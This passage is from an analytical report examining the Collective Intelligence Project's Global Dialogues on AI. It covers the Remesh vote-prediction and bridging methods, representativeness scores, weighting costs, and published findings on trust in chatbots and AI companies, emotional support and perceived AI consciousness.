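4. For a missing vote, the software multiplies the two short lists together, number by number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

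The chance that a person agrees with an answer is σ(*u* · *W*<sup>T</sup>*e*), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two hidden dimensions and a participant's list is (2, −1). For an answer whose short list is (1, 0.5), the total is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives an 82% chance of agreement. For an answer at (−0.5, 1), the total is −1 − 1 = −2, which gives a 12% chance. The software records "agree" for the first answer and "disagree" for the second. It then calculates the percentage of each group that agrees with each answer, counting real and predicted votes together.

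A language model lets the software make predictions about an answer with hardly any votes by learning from votes on answers similar in meaning. Konya and colleagues found that the number of votes needed from each person stays constant as the numbers of people and answers grow, which makes a 30-minute session with 1,000 people feasible.

Poll questions need no predictions, since every participant answers them directly. The percentages that CIP most often publicises appear to come from poll questions. Predictions matter when CIP reports how much support a participant's own words received, or when it ranks the answers to an open question.

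### How far to trust the predictions

A model can predict most votes correctly and still give a wrong estimate of how much support an answer has, because its mistakes don't have to cancel out. Suppose 80% of people agree with an answer. A model that predicted agreement from everybody would be 80% accurate but would overestimate support at 100%. A model that got a fifth of the supporters and a fifth of the opponents wrong would also be 80% accurate, but it would underestimate support at 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

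Lequeu and colleagues tested this problem on 14 consultations from Remesh, Polis and the French platform Make.org. They hid 15% of the votes from each model and compared its predictions with the hidden votes. Their accuracy measure averages a model's success on "agree" and "disagree" votes, so a model that always predicts agreement scores 50%. Even this measure was a poor guide to how much a model distorted the overall results. The most accurate model ranked only fifth or sixth on their measures of distortion.

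One of these measures takes each statement, finds the demographic group whose support the model misjudged most, and averages those errors across statements. The best model's average error was 21.7 percentage points. That is a large error for anyone who wants to know what different groups agree on, but part of it probably comes from the test. The two Remesh datasets that include demographic details average less than one hidden vote per statement, so the "true" support in a group may be based on very few people's votes.

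In the comparison, STUMP was slightly less accurate than the most accurate method but distorted the results much less, and it offered the best compromise overall. Lequeu and colleagues still concluded that no existing method was good enough for democratic use. They also found that more votes per person improved both accuracy and the estimates for groups, whereas Konya and colleagues had reported no gain in accuracy beyond five votes. In a consultation held in 22 languages, the models performed worse in some languages than in others, which is a concern for any process that mixes seven languages.

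Lequeu and colleagues rebuilt STUMP from the published description, left out one component, and did not test the system Remesh runs today, which may well do better. CIP could measure that system's accuracy in its own rounds by hiding some votes and predicting them, then publish the errors by region and language.

### Ranking answers by their lowest support

The Collective Intelligence Project says that Global Dialogues uses bridging along with other ways of combining answers, but the Project doesn't give a formula for bridging. In published work on Remesh, an answer's bridging score is usually the lowest level of agreement it gets from any group.

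Suppose a round has two groups of equal size:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 95% | 45% | 70% | 45% |
| Answer B | 70% | 65% | 67.5% | 65% |

A has the higher average support, although most of the second group doesn't agree with it. B's minimum support across the groups is 20 points higher than A's. B also scores slightly higher (0.46 against 0.43) on the formula that Polis used in the Summit for Democracy pilot, which multiplies the groups' support together.

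The minimum has an obvious weakness, which is that one group can sink an answer however small the group is and however much everyone else likes it. Konya and colleagues acknowledged this in the policy projects and proposed a more flexible score, a weighted average in which group *j* has the weight

*w<sub>j</sub>* = e<sup>α(*b* − *a<sub>j</sub>*)</sup> × *s<sub>j</sub>*<sup>β</sup>

Here *a<sub>j</sub>* is the group's support, *b* is the lowest support in any group, and *s<sub>j</sub>* is the group's share of the population. With α = 0 and β = 1, the score is the ordinary average. As α grows, the least supportive group counts for more, and the score approaches *b*. With α = 2 in the example, A scores 58% and B scores 67%. Calculation can't settle the choice of α, because it depends on how much weight a dissatisfied minority should have.

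The minimum is also sensitive to chance. If ten groups of 50 people are drawn from populations that all support an answer at exactly 70%, each group's result will typically miss 70% by 6 or 7 points, and the lowest of the ten will usually be near 60%. Adding more groups pushes the minimum lower. In the policy projects, Konya and colleagues limited this effect by using only groups of at least 100 people to measure support for the finished policies. A round of 1,000 people divided among dozens of countries can't reach that group size in most of them.

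Wrong predictions add to the problem. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process on Remesh with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The researchers worried that the minimum would exclude a statement that both sides supported because the model had predicted, perhaps wrongly, that some subgroup would dislike it. They therefore made a second selection with a different formula and kept the statements that passed either test. An AI model drafted final statements from the selected ones, and participants voted on these directly, so the published support of at least 84% on each side came from real votes. Adding a similar final vote to the Global Dialogues would be sensible and would take only a few minutes.

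### Whether this is deliberation

CIP calls its rounds "deliberative dialogues" and says that, unlike ordinary polls, they are designed to bring out "considered judgments after exposure to tradeoffs, disagreement, and collective reasoning". James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, had earlier used "considered judgment" for what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider an issue. A deliberative poll provides that opportunity through reading, discussion and questions to experts.

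A Global Dialogue has much less of this. Participants have only half an hour to answer dozens of questions. They read one another's answers and vote on them, but they can't reply, ask what somebody meant or defend a view that others have rejected. Neither CIP nor Banks mentions small-group discussion, or asking the same question at the start and end of a session. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) group Remesh with Polis and similar systems, and write that most such methods do little or nothing to invite people to reflect on their own positions.

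CIP's answer rests mainly on the scenarios, which it reports were "particularly effective at helping participants navigate complex tradeoffs" in the pilot. This is plausible, because people who must give up a medical advance to prevent a monopoly have to weigh one against the other, while people asked only whether monopolies are bad do not. Reading other people's answers may also bring up considerations that a participant had missed. Keeping participants apart can also help. A confident speaker can sway a small group, and Konya and colleagues argue that text-only exchanges, in which participants never get to know one another, reduce bias.

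But CIP offers no comparison to support its claim about scenarios, and ordinary surveys can include scenarios too. The closest evidence comes from the policy projects, where Konya and colleagues asked some questions twice. After each dialogue, more people said that the public had useful insights into how AI should answer difficult questions. After reviewing a policy clause by clause, more people supported it. Opinions can therefore change during a Remesh session. But there was no control group, both shifts were in the direction the organisers would have hoped for, and spending an hour contributing to a public consultation might itself improve people's opinion of such consultations. Those sessions also began by teaching participants about the issue.

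In Taiwan's poll, support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from 83% to 56% in an afternoon. A Global Dialogue would have measured support only once, so nobody could have told whether the result was closer to participants' initial view or their later one.

CIP could easily test whether reading and voting on other people's answers changes what participants think. It could ask a random half of them a question before they see anyone else's answers and the other half afterwards, then compare the responses. Until someone does this, the results are best treated as a good survey with open answers and some exposure to other views. They show what people think after a few minutes' thought, but CIP hasn't shown that they are considered judgments in Fishkin's sense.

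### The rounds so far

Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, list seven rounds:

| Round | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,280 | about 60 |
| 2 | 1,105 | about 55 |
| 3 | 971 | 63 |
| 4 | 1,050 | 57 |
| 5 | 1,057 | about 60 |
| 6 | 1,037 | about 60 |
| 7 | 1,022 | 65 |

The first of these is probably the late-2024 pilot, which CIP says had 1,200 participants from 68 countries. The other six would then be the six rounds that CIP counts in 2025. CIP first planned monthly rounds but settled on one every two months, and had completed five by the beginning of September 2025.

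The themes are harder to match to particular rounds. The first dialogue was about people's fears, dreams and hopes for a future with AI, according to a library entry for the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues on AI* (2025). Relationships between people and AI came up within the first three rounds. Other topics in 2025 included the personality of AI systems, the standing instructions developers give them, and end-of-life care.

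CIP says it engaged "over 10,000 participants" in 2025, but the table shows only 6,242 in rounds 2 to 7 and 7,522 in all seven rounds. Unfinished sessions could explain only a little of the gap. About 90% of the people recruited for the policy projects completed them, and at that rate about 6,900 people would have started rounds 2 to 7. CIP may also be counting other consultations, but the smaller total is safer to use.

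Each round recruits its own sample, so the tracking questions can show only net changes in public opinion. If a tenth of the public lost trust in AI companies between two rounds and another tenth gained it, the overall figure would stay the same. When a reader asked about the methods behind one set of findings, the Collective Intelligence Project replied that the findings came from a single round and that an update on trust would cover all rounds.

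A panel, in which the same people answer repeatedly, would reveal such shifts. CIP promised to introduce panels and an annual index of trust and expectations in 2026, and to include more countries in the Global South. It is unclear whether the panels have begun. Hadfield and Konya published their list in February 2026, so it doesn't cover any rounds CIP has held since.

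## Who the Global Dialogues reach

In its review of 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project calls the Global Dialogues "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI. This claim matters because a developer could reasonably ignore a survey of AI enthusiasts, even if they came from many countries. "Representative" can mean that participants resemble the world's population in age, gender and country, or that they also think like other people of the same age, gender and country. Population statistics are enough to check the demographic match, but checking whether participants think like their peers requires other surveys.

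Hadfield and Konya measured the resemblance in *The Global Representativeness Index*. Neither is an outsider, since they give their affiliations as CIP and Remesh, whose platform hosts the rounds. They also thank Prolific's staff for their help. Even so, many of their results are unflattering, and they have published their code and data so others can repeat the calculations.

### How the index works

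The Global Representativeness Index (GRI) scores a sample from 0 to 1. It divides people into groups, such as men and women or the residents of each country, and compares each group's share of the sample, *p<sub>i</sub>*, with its share of the population, *q<sub>i</sub>*:

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |*p<sub>i</sub>* − *q<sub>i</sub>*|

The formula halves the total because every misplaced person counts twice, once in a group with too many people and once in a group with too few. Suppose the population has three groups:

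| Group | Share of population | Share of sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| B | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| C | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

The differences add up to 0.4, and the GRI is 1 minus half of that, or 0.8. This means a fifth of the sample would have to come from different groups for it to match the population.

The population shares for age, gender, country and urban or rural residence come from the United Nations. Those for religion come from Pew Research Center data for 2010, which may overstate the number of believers in countries that have since become more secular. The shares count everyone in the world equally. Hadfield and Konya point out that a survey on AI governance could instead give more weight to countries with more influence over AI.

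### Scores over seven rounds

These are the average scores for the first seven Global Dialogues, with the highest score that a sample of 1,000 could be expected to reach where Hadfield and Konya calculated one:

| Characteristic | Average GRI | Highest attainable |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 | |
| Continent | 0.83 | |
| Religion | 0.81 | |
| Region (22 of them) | 0.76 | |
| Age group | 0.72 | |
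| Urban or rural | 0.63 | |
| Country | 0.60 | |
| Country and religion | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Country and urban or rural | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 | 0.79 |

The scores fall as the groups get smaller. Almost any survey can recruit equal numbers of men and women, and the Global Dialogues do. Combining country, gender and age produces 2,699 groups, more than twice the number of participants, so even an ideal sample would miss many of them. Hadfield and Konya simulated 1,000 ideal samples, which scored 0.79 on average. The Global Dialogues score 43% of that, or about 0.34. Hadfield and Konya propose rating any score below 0.4 as "poor".

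The regional score of 0.76 is surprising because Prolific sets its quotas by region. If it had filled every quota, and its regions matched the UN's, the score would be close to 1. Instead, about a quarter of the places went to people from the wrong regions. Some of the gap may come from different regional boundaries, and some from Prolific giving places to other regions when one fills slowly.

Apart from country, the single characteristic on which the sample is least representative is urban or rural residence. Because there are only two groups, a score of 0.63 means that the urban share of the sample is about 37 percentage points too high. The UN estimated that 45% of the world's people lived in rural areas in 2018, so only about 8% of participants can have lived there.

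Only the age score clearly improved, from 0.66 in round 1 to 0.76 in round 6. The Collective Intelligence Project has since published scores for an eighth round, which had 904 participants. In that round, the age score was down to 0.70, and the combined score for country, gender and age was 0.30, the lowest so far. The combined score fell partly because the sample was smaller, which also lowers the highest attainable score.

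### What weighting costs

Researchers usually correct a mismatched sample by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the example above, people in group A get a weight of 0.67, those in B get 1.33 and those in C get 2. If 80% of group A, 60% of group B and 30% of group C support a policy, the raw result is 69%, which is too high because the sample has too many people from A. After weighting, it is 62%, the correct figure for this population.

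Weighting makes the result less precise, because it relies heavily on the few people in the groups that the survey had trouble reaching. The design effect measures this cost:

design effect = Σ *q<sub>i</sub>*² / *p<sub>i</sub>*

In the example, the design effect is 0.16/0.6 + 0.16/0.3 + 0.04/0.1 = 1.2. The effective sample size is the number of participants divided by the design effect, so 1,000 people in these proportions give about the same precision as 833 people from a sample that needed no weighting.

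Two samples with nearly the same GRI can have very different design effects. If the sample were split 50%, 49% and 1%, its GRI would be 0.81, slightly better than before. But its design effect would be 4.6, so 1,000 participants would give only as much precision as a simple random sample of about 215, because ten people in group C would have to represent a fifth of the population. Recruiting too few people from a group makes the results unreliable in this way, while recruiting too many wastes money.

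The average design effect in the Global Dialogues is 3.04 for country, gender and age combined, and the average effective sample size is 189 out of about 1,075 participants. The effective sample size was lowest in round 2, at 136, and highest in round 4, at 233. For country and urban or rural residence, the design effect is 11.4 and the effective sample size is only about 96, because the few rural participants represent nearly half of the world's population.

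### Why 189 is not a third of the sample

Hadfield and Konya write that weighting uses up roughly two-thirds of the data, and their table gives the "precision" retained as 33.5%. The figure of 189, which is about 18% of 1,075, comes from a different formula.

The 33.5% is the average of 1 divided by each round's design effect. If that were the whole cost, the effective sample size would be about 1,075/3.04, or 354. To get 189, Hadfield and Konya also multiply by *f*, which they define as the share of respondents who belong to a group in the population data:

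effective sample size = *N* × *f* / design effect

They don't report *f*, but their averages imply that it is about 0.53 (189 × 3.04 / 1,075). The effective sample size is then 1,075 × 0.53 / 3.04, or about 18% of the sample. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Methodology* leaves *f* out of its formula for the effective sample size, although CIP's results page still gives 189.

An *f* of 0.53 is hard to explain. Taken literally, it means that nearly half the participants did not fit any group in the UN's data, even though everyone has an age and lives somewhere, and the data cover 237 countries and areas. If the software failed to match these people, perhaps because the survey and the UN label their groups differently, the GRI of 0.34 is also too low. The formula treats every unmatched person as misplaced, so with 47% unmatched, no sample could score above 0.53. If *f* measures something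 else, the paper's definition is wrong. Publishing *f* for each round, with a list of the unmatched groups, would show which explanation is correct.

Until then, readers can reasonably treat 189 as the cautious estimate and 354 as the generous one. When opinion on a question is evenly split, a simple random sample of 1,075 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The margin is about 5 points for a sample of 354 and about 7 points for a sample of 189. Even these margins assume that Prolific's members are a random selection of the people in each group.

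The wider margins matter most when CIP reports trends. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, agreement rose slightly from round to round, across three rounds, that AI could make better decisions for people than their government representatives. With an effective sample of 189 in each round, a change of less than about 10 percentage points between two rounds could easily be due to chance. Even with the full headcount, the threshold would be about 4 points. If opinion had not changed, three results would still come out in rising order one time in six.

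CIP's snapshot gives the size of each sample but does not mention weights or margins of error. If the percentages are unweighted, they have less random error than weighted ones would, but they describe a sample far more urban than the world's population.

Results for single countries are even less reliable. A round averages about 18 participants per country, and a sample that size has a margin of error of roughly 23 points.

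### The World Values Survey and others

The paper's most useful comparison is with the World Values Survey, a long-running academic study that samples randomly within each country. Both projects aim to describe the whole world.

| | Global Dialogues | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Average participants per round | about 1,075 | about 57,600 |
| Average countries per round | about 59 | about 40 |
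| GRI: country, gender and age | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| GRI: country and religion | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| GRI: country and urban or rural | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| GRI: age group | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| GRI: urban or rural | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Effective sample size (country, gender and age) | 189 | 5,695 |

The Global Dialogues score higher than the World Values Survey on every measure that includes country, because they recruit from more countries and roughly in proportion to population. The World Values Survey does better on age and much better on reaching rural people. Its effective sample is also about 30 times as large, which would reduce the margin of error from 7 points to a little over 1.

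The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Representativeness Index* (GRI) website sums this up as "Deliberate design beats raw sample size". It reports a 40% to 70% advantage for the Global Dialogues on the combined characteristics, but the published averages give a range of 30% to 75%. The claim also depends on using the GRI as the measure, and surveys score lower on it for collecting extra data.

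In a hypothetical world of two equally large countries, a survey of 500 people in each has a perfect GRI of 1 and an effective sample size of 1,000. If the researchers interview another 4,000 people in the first country, the GRI falls to 0.6, but the effective sample size rises to 1,800. The survey is now more informative, and anyone who prefers the original sample can ignore the new interviews.

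Something similar happens in the World Values Survey, which interviews roughly as many people in a small country as in a large one. Much of its low score comes from overrepresenting small countries, which weighting can correct. More seriously, it leaves out many countries altogether, and weighting can't supply views from a country where nobody took part. The Global Dialogues have the same problem to a lesser extent.

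CIP's website also compares the Global Dialogues with Pew's international survey, the Afrobarometer and the Latinobarómetro. It scores each of these surveys against only the countries that survey covers, so their scores of 0.48 to 0.53 for country, gender and age can't be ranked against the Global Dialogues' 0.34, which is a score for the whole world. The comparison leaves out the Gallup World Poll, which interviews people in more than 140 countries.

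CIP's claim is therefore true in a narrow sense. Of the two global surveys that Hadfield and Konya tested, the Global Dialogues are closer to the world's population in their mix of countries, but not in age or rural residence, and their estimates are much less precise.

### What demographic matching cannot fix

Hadfield and Konya acknowledge that a sample with a high GRI can still give biased results if the people within each group are unusual. A 30-year-old Kenyan woman who earns money from online studies counts the same in the index as one who rarely goes online, though the two may have very different experiences of AI. All Global Dialogues participants belong to an online panel.

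A British survey shows how large the difference can be. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) used Prolific to survey 2,002 adults in December 2025, matching them to the population by age, gender and region. Of these, 92.7% had used a large language model. The paper cites two other British surveys with much lower figures, 40% in 2025 and 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Rapid growth in AI use could explain some of the gap with the earlier survey but not the gap with the later one. The Prolific sample was also well educated and confident with technology, with 59% holding a degree and 89% rating their digital skills as good or very good.

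A gap like this can change results considerably. Suppose 80% of people who have used AI think it is beneficial, compared with 40% of those who haven't. If 58% of the population has used it, 63% of the population thinks it is beneficial. In a sample where 93% have used it, the figure is 77%. Weighting by age, gender and country would do little to remove this 14-point difference, because AI users would still be overrepresented among people of the same age, gender and country.

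CIP could partly correct for this by asking about AI use in the same words as a high-quality national survey and weighting the answers to match that survey's results. This would work only where such a survey exists, and many of the 60 or so countries don't have one. The weighting also wouldn't correct for differences among people who use AI equally often.

How researchers advertise a study can make the problem worse. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that its American participants were unusually familiar with generative AI. It attributes this partly to recruiting on Prolific, whose members tend to know more about technology than the general public, and partly to mentioning generative AI in the invitation's title. Any round of the Global Dialogues that advertises its subject will attract the same kind of volunteer.

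*Hybrid Panels* (2026) provides some evidence that people who like AI are more willing to take part. It asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combined humans and AI. Those who said they probably would had a more positive attitude to AI than those who said they probably wouldn't (average scores of 3.63 and 3.13). The two groups did not differ in education, so weighting by education would not have closed the gap in attitudes. A panel that includes AI members may put off sceptics more than an ordinary survey about AI does, so the effect in the Global Dialogues could be smaller.

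Panel members may also use AI to write their answers, a particular worry for a process that depends on open questions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found that this was uncommon and that a small number of people accounted for most of it, although researchers routinely approved these submissions. The paper's survey of 2,500 Prolific members in July 2026 covered only the United States, Britain and Canada, so it can't show whether people elsewhere use AI more often, for example to help them write in a second language.

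### How the answers compare with other surveys

Panel bias shows most clearly in how much participants use AI. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, "67% of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly". Enock and Margetts cite an estimate that only 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI by early 2026. Even if all those users turned to it for emotional support every month, the worldwide figure would be less than a third of CIP's, so the 67% may accurately describe the participants but cannot describe the world's population.

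The British survey suggests that the wording or the mix of countries matters too. Only 31% of its weekly AI users said they used AI for personal and emotional support, even though they also came from Prolific. CIP's question may have covered a wider range of conversations, or participants in other countries may use AI for support more often than people in Britain do.

The same caution applies to Banks's report that about half the participants in the first three rounds used AI every day by choice. People can interpret "AI" broadly enough to include maps and film recommendations, so this figure isn't directly comparable with estimates for generative AI. But it is hard to reconcile with Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, in which a median of 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI and 47% had heard a little.

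Attitudes are harder to compare, because no two surveys asked the same question:

| Survey | Question, in shortened form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues, first three rounds | Has AI made your life better? | 71% said it had |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Will AI make community well-being better or worse? | 53% better, 23% worse |
| World Values Survey, latest round | Is AI good or bad for humanity? | Between 49% and 62% favourable |
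| Pew, 25 countries, 2025 | Are you more excited or more concerned about AI in daily life? | 16% more excited, 34% more concerned, 42% equally both |

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) reports the World Values Survey result, based on provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 country samples. It sorts people into 11 types by their values, excluding their views on AI. Support ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across the types, so the overall figure must lie between those two, and CIP's 53% on community well-being is also within that range. On this evidence, Global Dialogues participants are not obviously more hopeful about AI's effects on society than other people, although they use AI far more.

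Pew Research Center's results look much gloomier. In *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025), twice as many people were mainly concerned as mainly excited. But the most common answer was that they were equally concerned and excited. Someone who gave that answer could easily tell CIP that AI had improved their life and tell the World Values Survey that it was good for humanity. Pew's results also differ greatly from the World Values Survey's, so the wording and the choice of countries can produce a large gap even without an online panel.

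The choice of countries probably accounts for some of CIP's more positive results. Pew's median gives a small rich country the same weight as India, whereas the Global Dialogues recruit more people from populous regions. Flanders and Nungsari cite work by Gillespie and colleagues showing that trust in AI can be higher in many emerging economies than in advanced ones. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. A sample that resembled the world's population should therefore be more positive than the median country in Pew's survey, and part of the difference may be a genuine advantage of CIP's approach.

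There is also some evidence that frequent users both like AI and worry about it. In the British Prolific sample, 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits of AI chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks. An earlier survey of the British public found lower figures for both, with 63% calling language models beneficial and 47% expressing concern. The questions differed, but the comparison suggests that panel bias may not always make AI look better. It may instead exaggerate the share of people with strong views and undercount those who have never given the subject much thought.

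CIP could run a more direct test at little expense. Its next round could include Pew's question about excitement and concern, word for word, and CIP could then compare the answers in the countries that both surveys cover. Combining several rounds would give enough participants for a rough comparison in the largest countries. Any remaining gap would measure the panel's bias better than any comparison of differently worded questions.

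### How many people took part

CIP and its partners have published three totals for roughly the same period:

| Published total | What it is said to cover | How it compares with the size of each round |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6,000 | Seven rounds (*2025 Global Dialogues Index*) | Rounds 2 to 7 had 6,242 participants |
| About 7,500 | Seven rounds (Hadfield and Konya) | Rounds 1 to 7 had 7,522 participants |
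| Over 10,000 | Six rounds in 2025 (CIP's review of the year) | No combination of the seven rounds reaches it |

The two smaller totals are compatible, since 7,522 is more than 6,000. But "more than 6,000" is probably the total without the 2024 pilot, which would mean CIP counted the pilot as a round but left out its participants.

The largest total, more than 10,000 participants, is hard to reconcile with the size of the rounds. CIP's review attributes it to six dialogues, which would have needed to average nearly 1,700 participants each, but the biggest round had 1,280. Even counting all eight rounds, including the 904 people in round 8, and a separate 2025 exercise in which about 1,000 Americans discussed political bias in AI, the total is only about 9,430.

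Smaller discrepancies are probably harmless. CIP's snapshot of trust lists 986 people for round 3, while Hadfield and Konya list 971, and the figures for the next three rounds differ by 5 to 8 people. Different rules for removing incomplete or careless answers would explain this.

The number of countries also varies. The Collective Intelligence Project told a reader that one round had participants from around 70 countries, and Banks gives "over 70" as the normal figure. But none of the seven rounds in the GRI paper had more than 65. The rounds together could have reached 70, since the countries change from round to round.

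The totals may count some people more than once, because a Prolific member can take part in several rounds unless CIP excludes previous participants. Repeat participation is most likely in regions where Prolific has few members. The number of different people in rounds 2 to 7 could be lower than 6,242, and CIP could find it by counting the distinct Prolific accounts.

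## What Global Dialogues participants said

Most of CIP's published results from the Global Dialogues describe attitudes, such as whether people trust chatbots or expect AI to cause job losses. A smaller number concern choices developers have to make, such as when an AI system should ask permission before it acts. CIP introduced its main findings from 2025 in *How the World Lives with AI*, which summarises the 2025 Global Dialogues Index. The summary pools seven rounds and rarely gives the round or the exact question behind a figure. This is a problem because CIP and its partners have given some figures two or three different meanings.

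### Control and culture in the 2024 pilot

The Collective Intelligence Project reports that more than 75% of participants in the 2024 pilot preferred international coordination on AI to a separate approach in each country. More than 75% also said they would give up significant benefits, including health advances and financial support, to prevent any single actor from dominating AI. One participant feared that if a government had full control, "it will be difficult for the public interest to be truly protected".

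The result on domination is stronger evidence than the one on coordination because people had to accept a loss, whereas few people object to countries cooperating when no downside is mentioned. But the loss was hypothetical, and CIP doesn't report how large the benefits were or how likely domination was. Someone willing to forgo a better treatment for colds might not forgo one for cancer. Both results are more relevant to governments, which can sign treaties and break up monopolies, than to developers deciding how to train a model.

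CIP found "upwards of a 15% shift" between the Global North and the Global South on cultural preservation, but did not report the question it asked or which group cared more. If about 200 of the 1,200 participants came from the Global North, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points, so a 15-point gap is probably real. One participant from a collectivist culture expected AI to bring about "a more individualistic world".

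Participants also seem to have liked being asked. Siddarth has said that each time, around 70% of them report never having felt listened to before. The quotation appears in AI for Humanity's *Sigmund Droid*, a newsletter from Fast Forward, a nonprofit accelerator that also funds CIP.

### Trust in chatbots and in their makers

CIP asked about trust in several rounds between March and August 2025. These are the results that Agnew published, with the shares of people who expressed neither trust nor distrust worked out from the rest:

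| | Trust | Distrust | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 56.6% | 15.5% | 27.9% |
| Faith and community leaders | 44.2% | about 29% | about 27% |
| AI companies | 34.6% | 36.9% | 28.5% |

Participants trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots. Other CIP texts report trust in chatbots at 50% or 55%, so the safest estimate is between 50% and 60%.

The Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP's) main conclusion is that people trust AI chatbots but not the companies that make them. However, CIP asked participants to rate whether chatbots act in their best interests and whether AI companies "do what is right", which are different questions. A person could consistently believe that a chatbot gives them good advice and that its maker treats artists or workers badly. Some of the 22-point gap may therefore come from the wording, and CIP could find out how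 much by asking the same question about both.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* goes further, claiming that "the same people" who trust AI systems deeply distrust AI companies. The totals do not show this, because the 56.6% who trusted chatbots and the 36.9% who distrusted the companies add up to less than 100% and could be separate groups. At least 22% of participants did trust chatbots without trusting the companies, though some of them may have had no strong view of the companies.

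The comparison with public institutions also favours chatbots, because people can choose and drop their own chatbot, and chatbots don't have to make decisions like raising taxes or refusing planning permission. CIP suggests a similar explanation, that people are responding to "consistent responsiveness and reliability" and not necessarily giving machines moral authority. High trust gives a developer a reason to warn users about mistakes, but it doesn't show whether that trust is deserved.

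### Three meanings of 58%

The most quoted result compares AI with elected politicians, and the figure of 58% has appeared with three different meanings:

| Where it appears | What 58% of people are said to think |
|---|---|
| Banks and AI for Humanity | They trust AI chatbots |
| The 2025 index, from the Collective Intelligence Project | They trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives |
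| The 2025 review, from the Collective Intelligence Project | AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives |

The simplest version, that 58% trust chatbots, is the most likely to be right. Banks and AI for Humanity both report it alongside a comparable figure for elected representatives, 30% in one and 28% in the other. The 58% figure is also close to Agnew's 56.6%.

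The version in the index is a different claim, because it requires comparing each person's two answers. If 58% trust chatbots and 30% trust representatives, at least 28% must trust chatbots more. The share could be as high as 100%, since someone who distrusts both may still distrust representatives more. It could be 58%, but it can't be calculated from the totals alone. CIP's open dataset should allow a direct count of the people who rated chatbots higher.

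The version in the review is almost certainly wrong. In *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, the Collective Intelligence Project's report on round 6, 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. CIP adds that this finding "has held steady" in every round. The index summary and Agnew both give 37%. The review refers to "local" representatives, but that word is unlikely to have added 20 points. More probably, somebody attached the trust figure to the wrong question.

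CIP made a similar mistake in the wording of its snapshot of trust, where it wrote that the global public "consistently reported" that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. Most participants did not say this, since agreement was 37% or 38%. This matters for democracy because a person can trust a chatbot more than a politician and still want a politician, whom voters can remove, to make the decisions.

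### Emotional support and romance

Round 4, in May 2025, asked about 1,058 participants about relationships between people and AI. CIP found that 42.8% used AI for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week, including 15% who did so daily. In the index, 67% did so at least once a month. That means about 28% used it weekly but not daily, 24% monthly but not weekly, and 33% less often or never. As the comparison with worldwide AI use showed, these figures are far more representative of an online panel than of the world's population.

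CIP concluded that AI had gone from a tool for tasks to "emotional infrastructure" in less than a year. A single round can't show a change over time, and CIP gives no earlier figure for comparison.

Participants were more accepting of AI companionship for others than for themselves. While 54% found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, 11% would personally consider a romantic relationship with an AI. Agnew mentions that the AI would have to become advanced enough, a condition the index leaves out, so the 11% includes people who would turn down every chatbot available in 2025.

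The two sources also describe the result on other people's AI romances differently. CIP reports that 17% consider AI romantic partners acceptable, but AI for Humanity reports that 17% "wouldn't mind if their partner did" have such a relationship. People would probably answer these questions differently, since a stranger's unusual relationship is much easier to tolerate than a partner's. CIP's wording is safer to use because CIP ran the survey.

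Banks describes an "emotional AI paradox", in which 55% of people worry about forming intimate connections with AI while nearly half use it for emotional support every week. This may not be a paradox, because the two shares add up to about 98%, so none of the worried people may have been weekly users. Even someone in both groups could sensibly ask a chatbot about an argument with a colleague without wanting an intimate connection with it.

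### Whether AI seems conscious

CIP has said in several places that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious, or that it "showed consciousness at some point". This is based on 36.3% of 1,023 people, whom the index describes more fully as having felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious".

That question combines two very different experiences. A person who felt understood after describing a bad day would answer yes, even if they were certain the chatbot felt nothing. The question was also about a momentary impression, which is weaker than a belief, like the passing feeling many people have had that a car was being stubborn.

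A follow-up question asked what the AI had said or done to create this impression, and Agnew quotes five of the answers:

| Answer, in shortened form | People who agreed |
|---|---|
| It slowly began to change its tone | 49 |
| It gave the feedback I expected | 45 |
| He says he understands human feelings | 39 |
| It selected the tasks I need | 38 |
| She understood exactly what I meant and made great suggestions | 34 |

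None of these people mentions consciousness. Expected feedback, well-chosen tasks and great suggestions mostly describe a useful assistant. The answers suggest that many of the 36.3% were reporting that they felt understood, so the share who seriously think AI may be conscious is probably lower. To measure that share, CIP would need to ask about consciousness separately.

CIP also asked 1,024 people what would convince them that an AI was conscious. These are the shares who found each behaviour somewhat or very convincing:

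| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Asks spontaneous questions that suggest curiosity | 58.3% |
| Learns and adapts significantly over time | 54.3% |
| Discusses its own goals, motivations or intentions | 49.5% |
| Makes statements of empathy | 36.5% |

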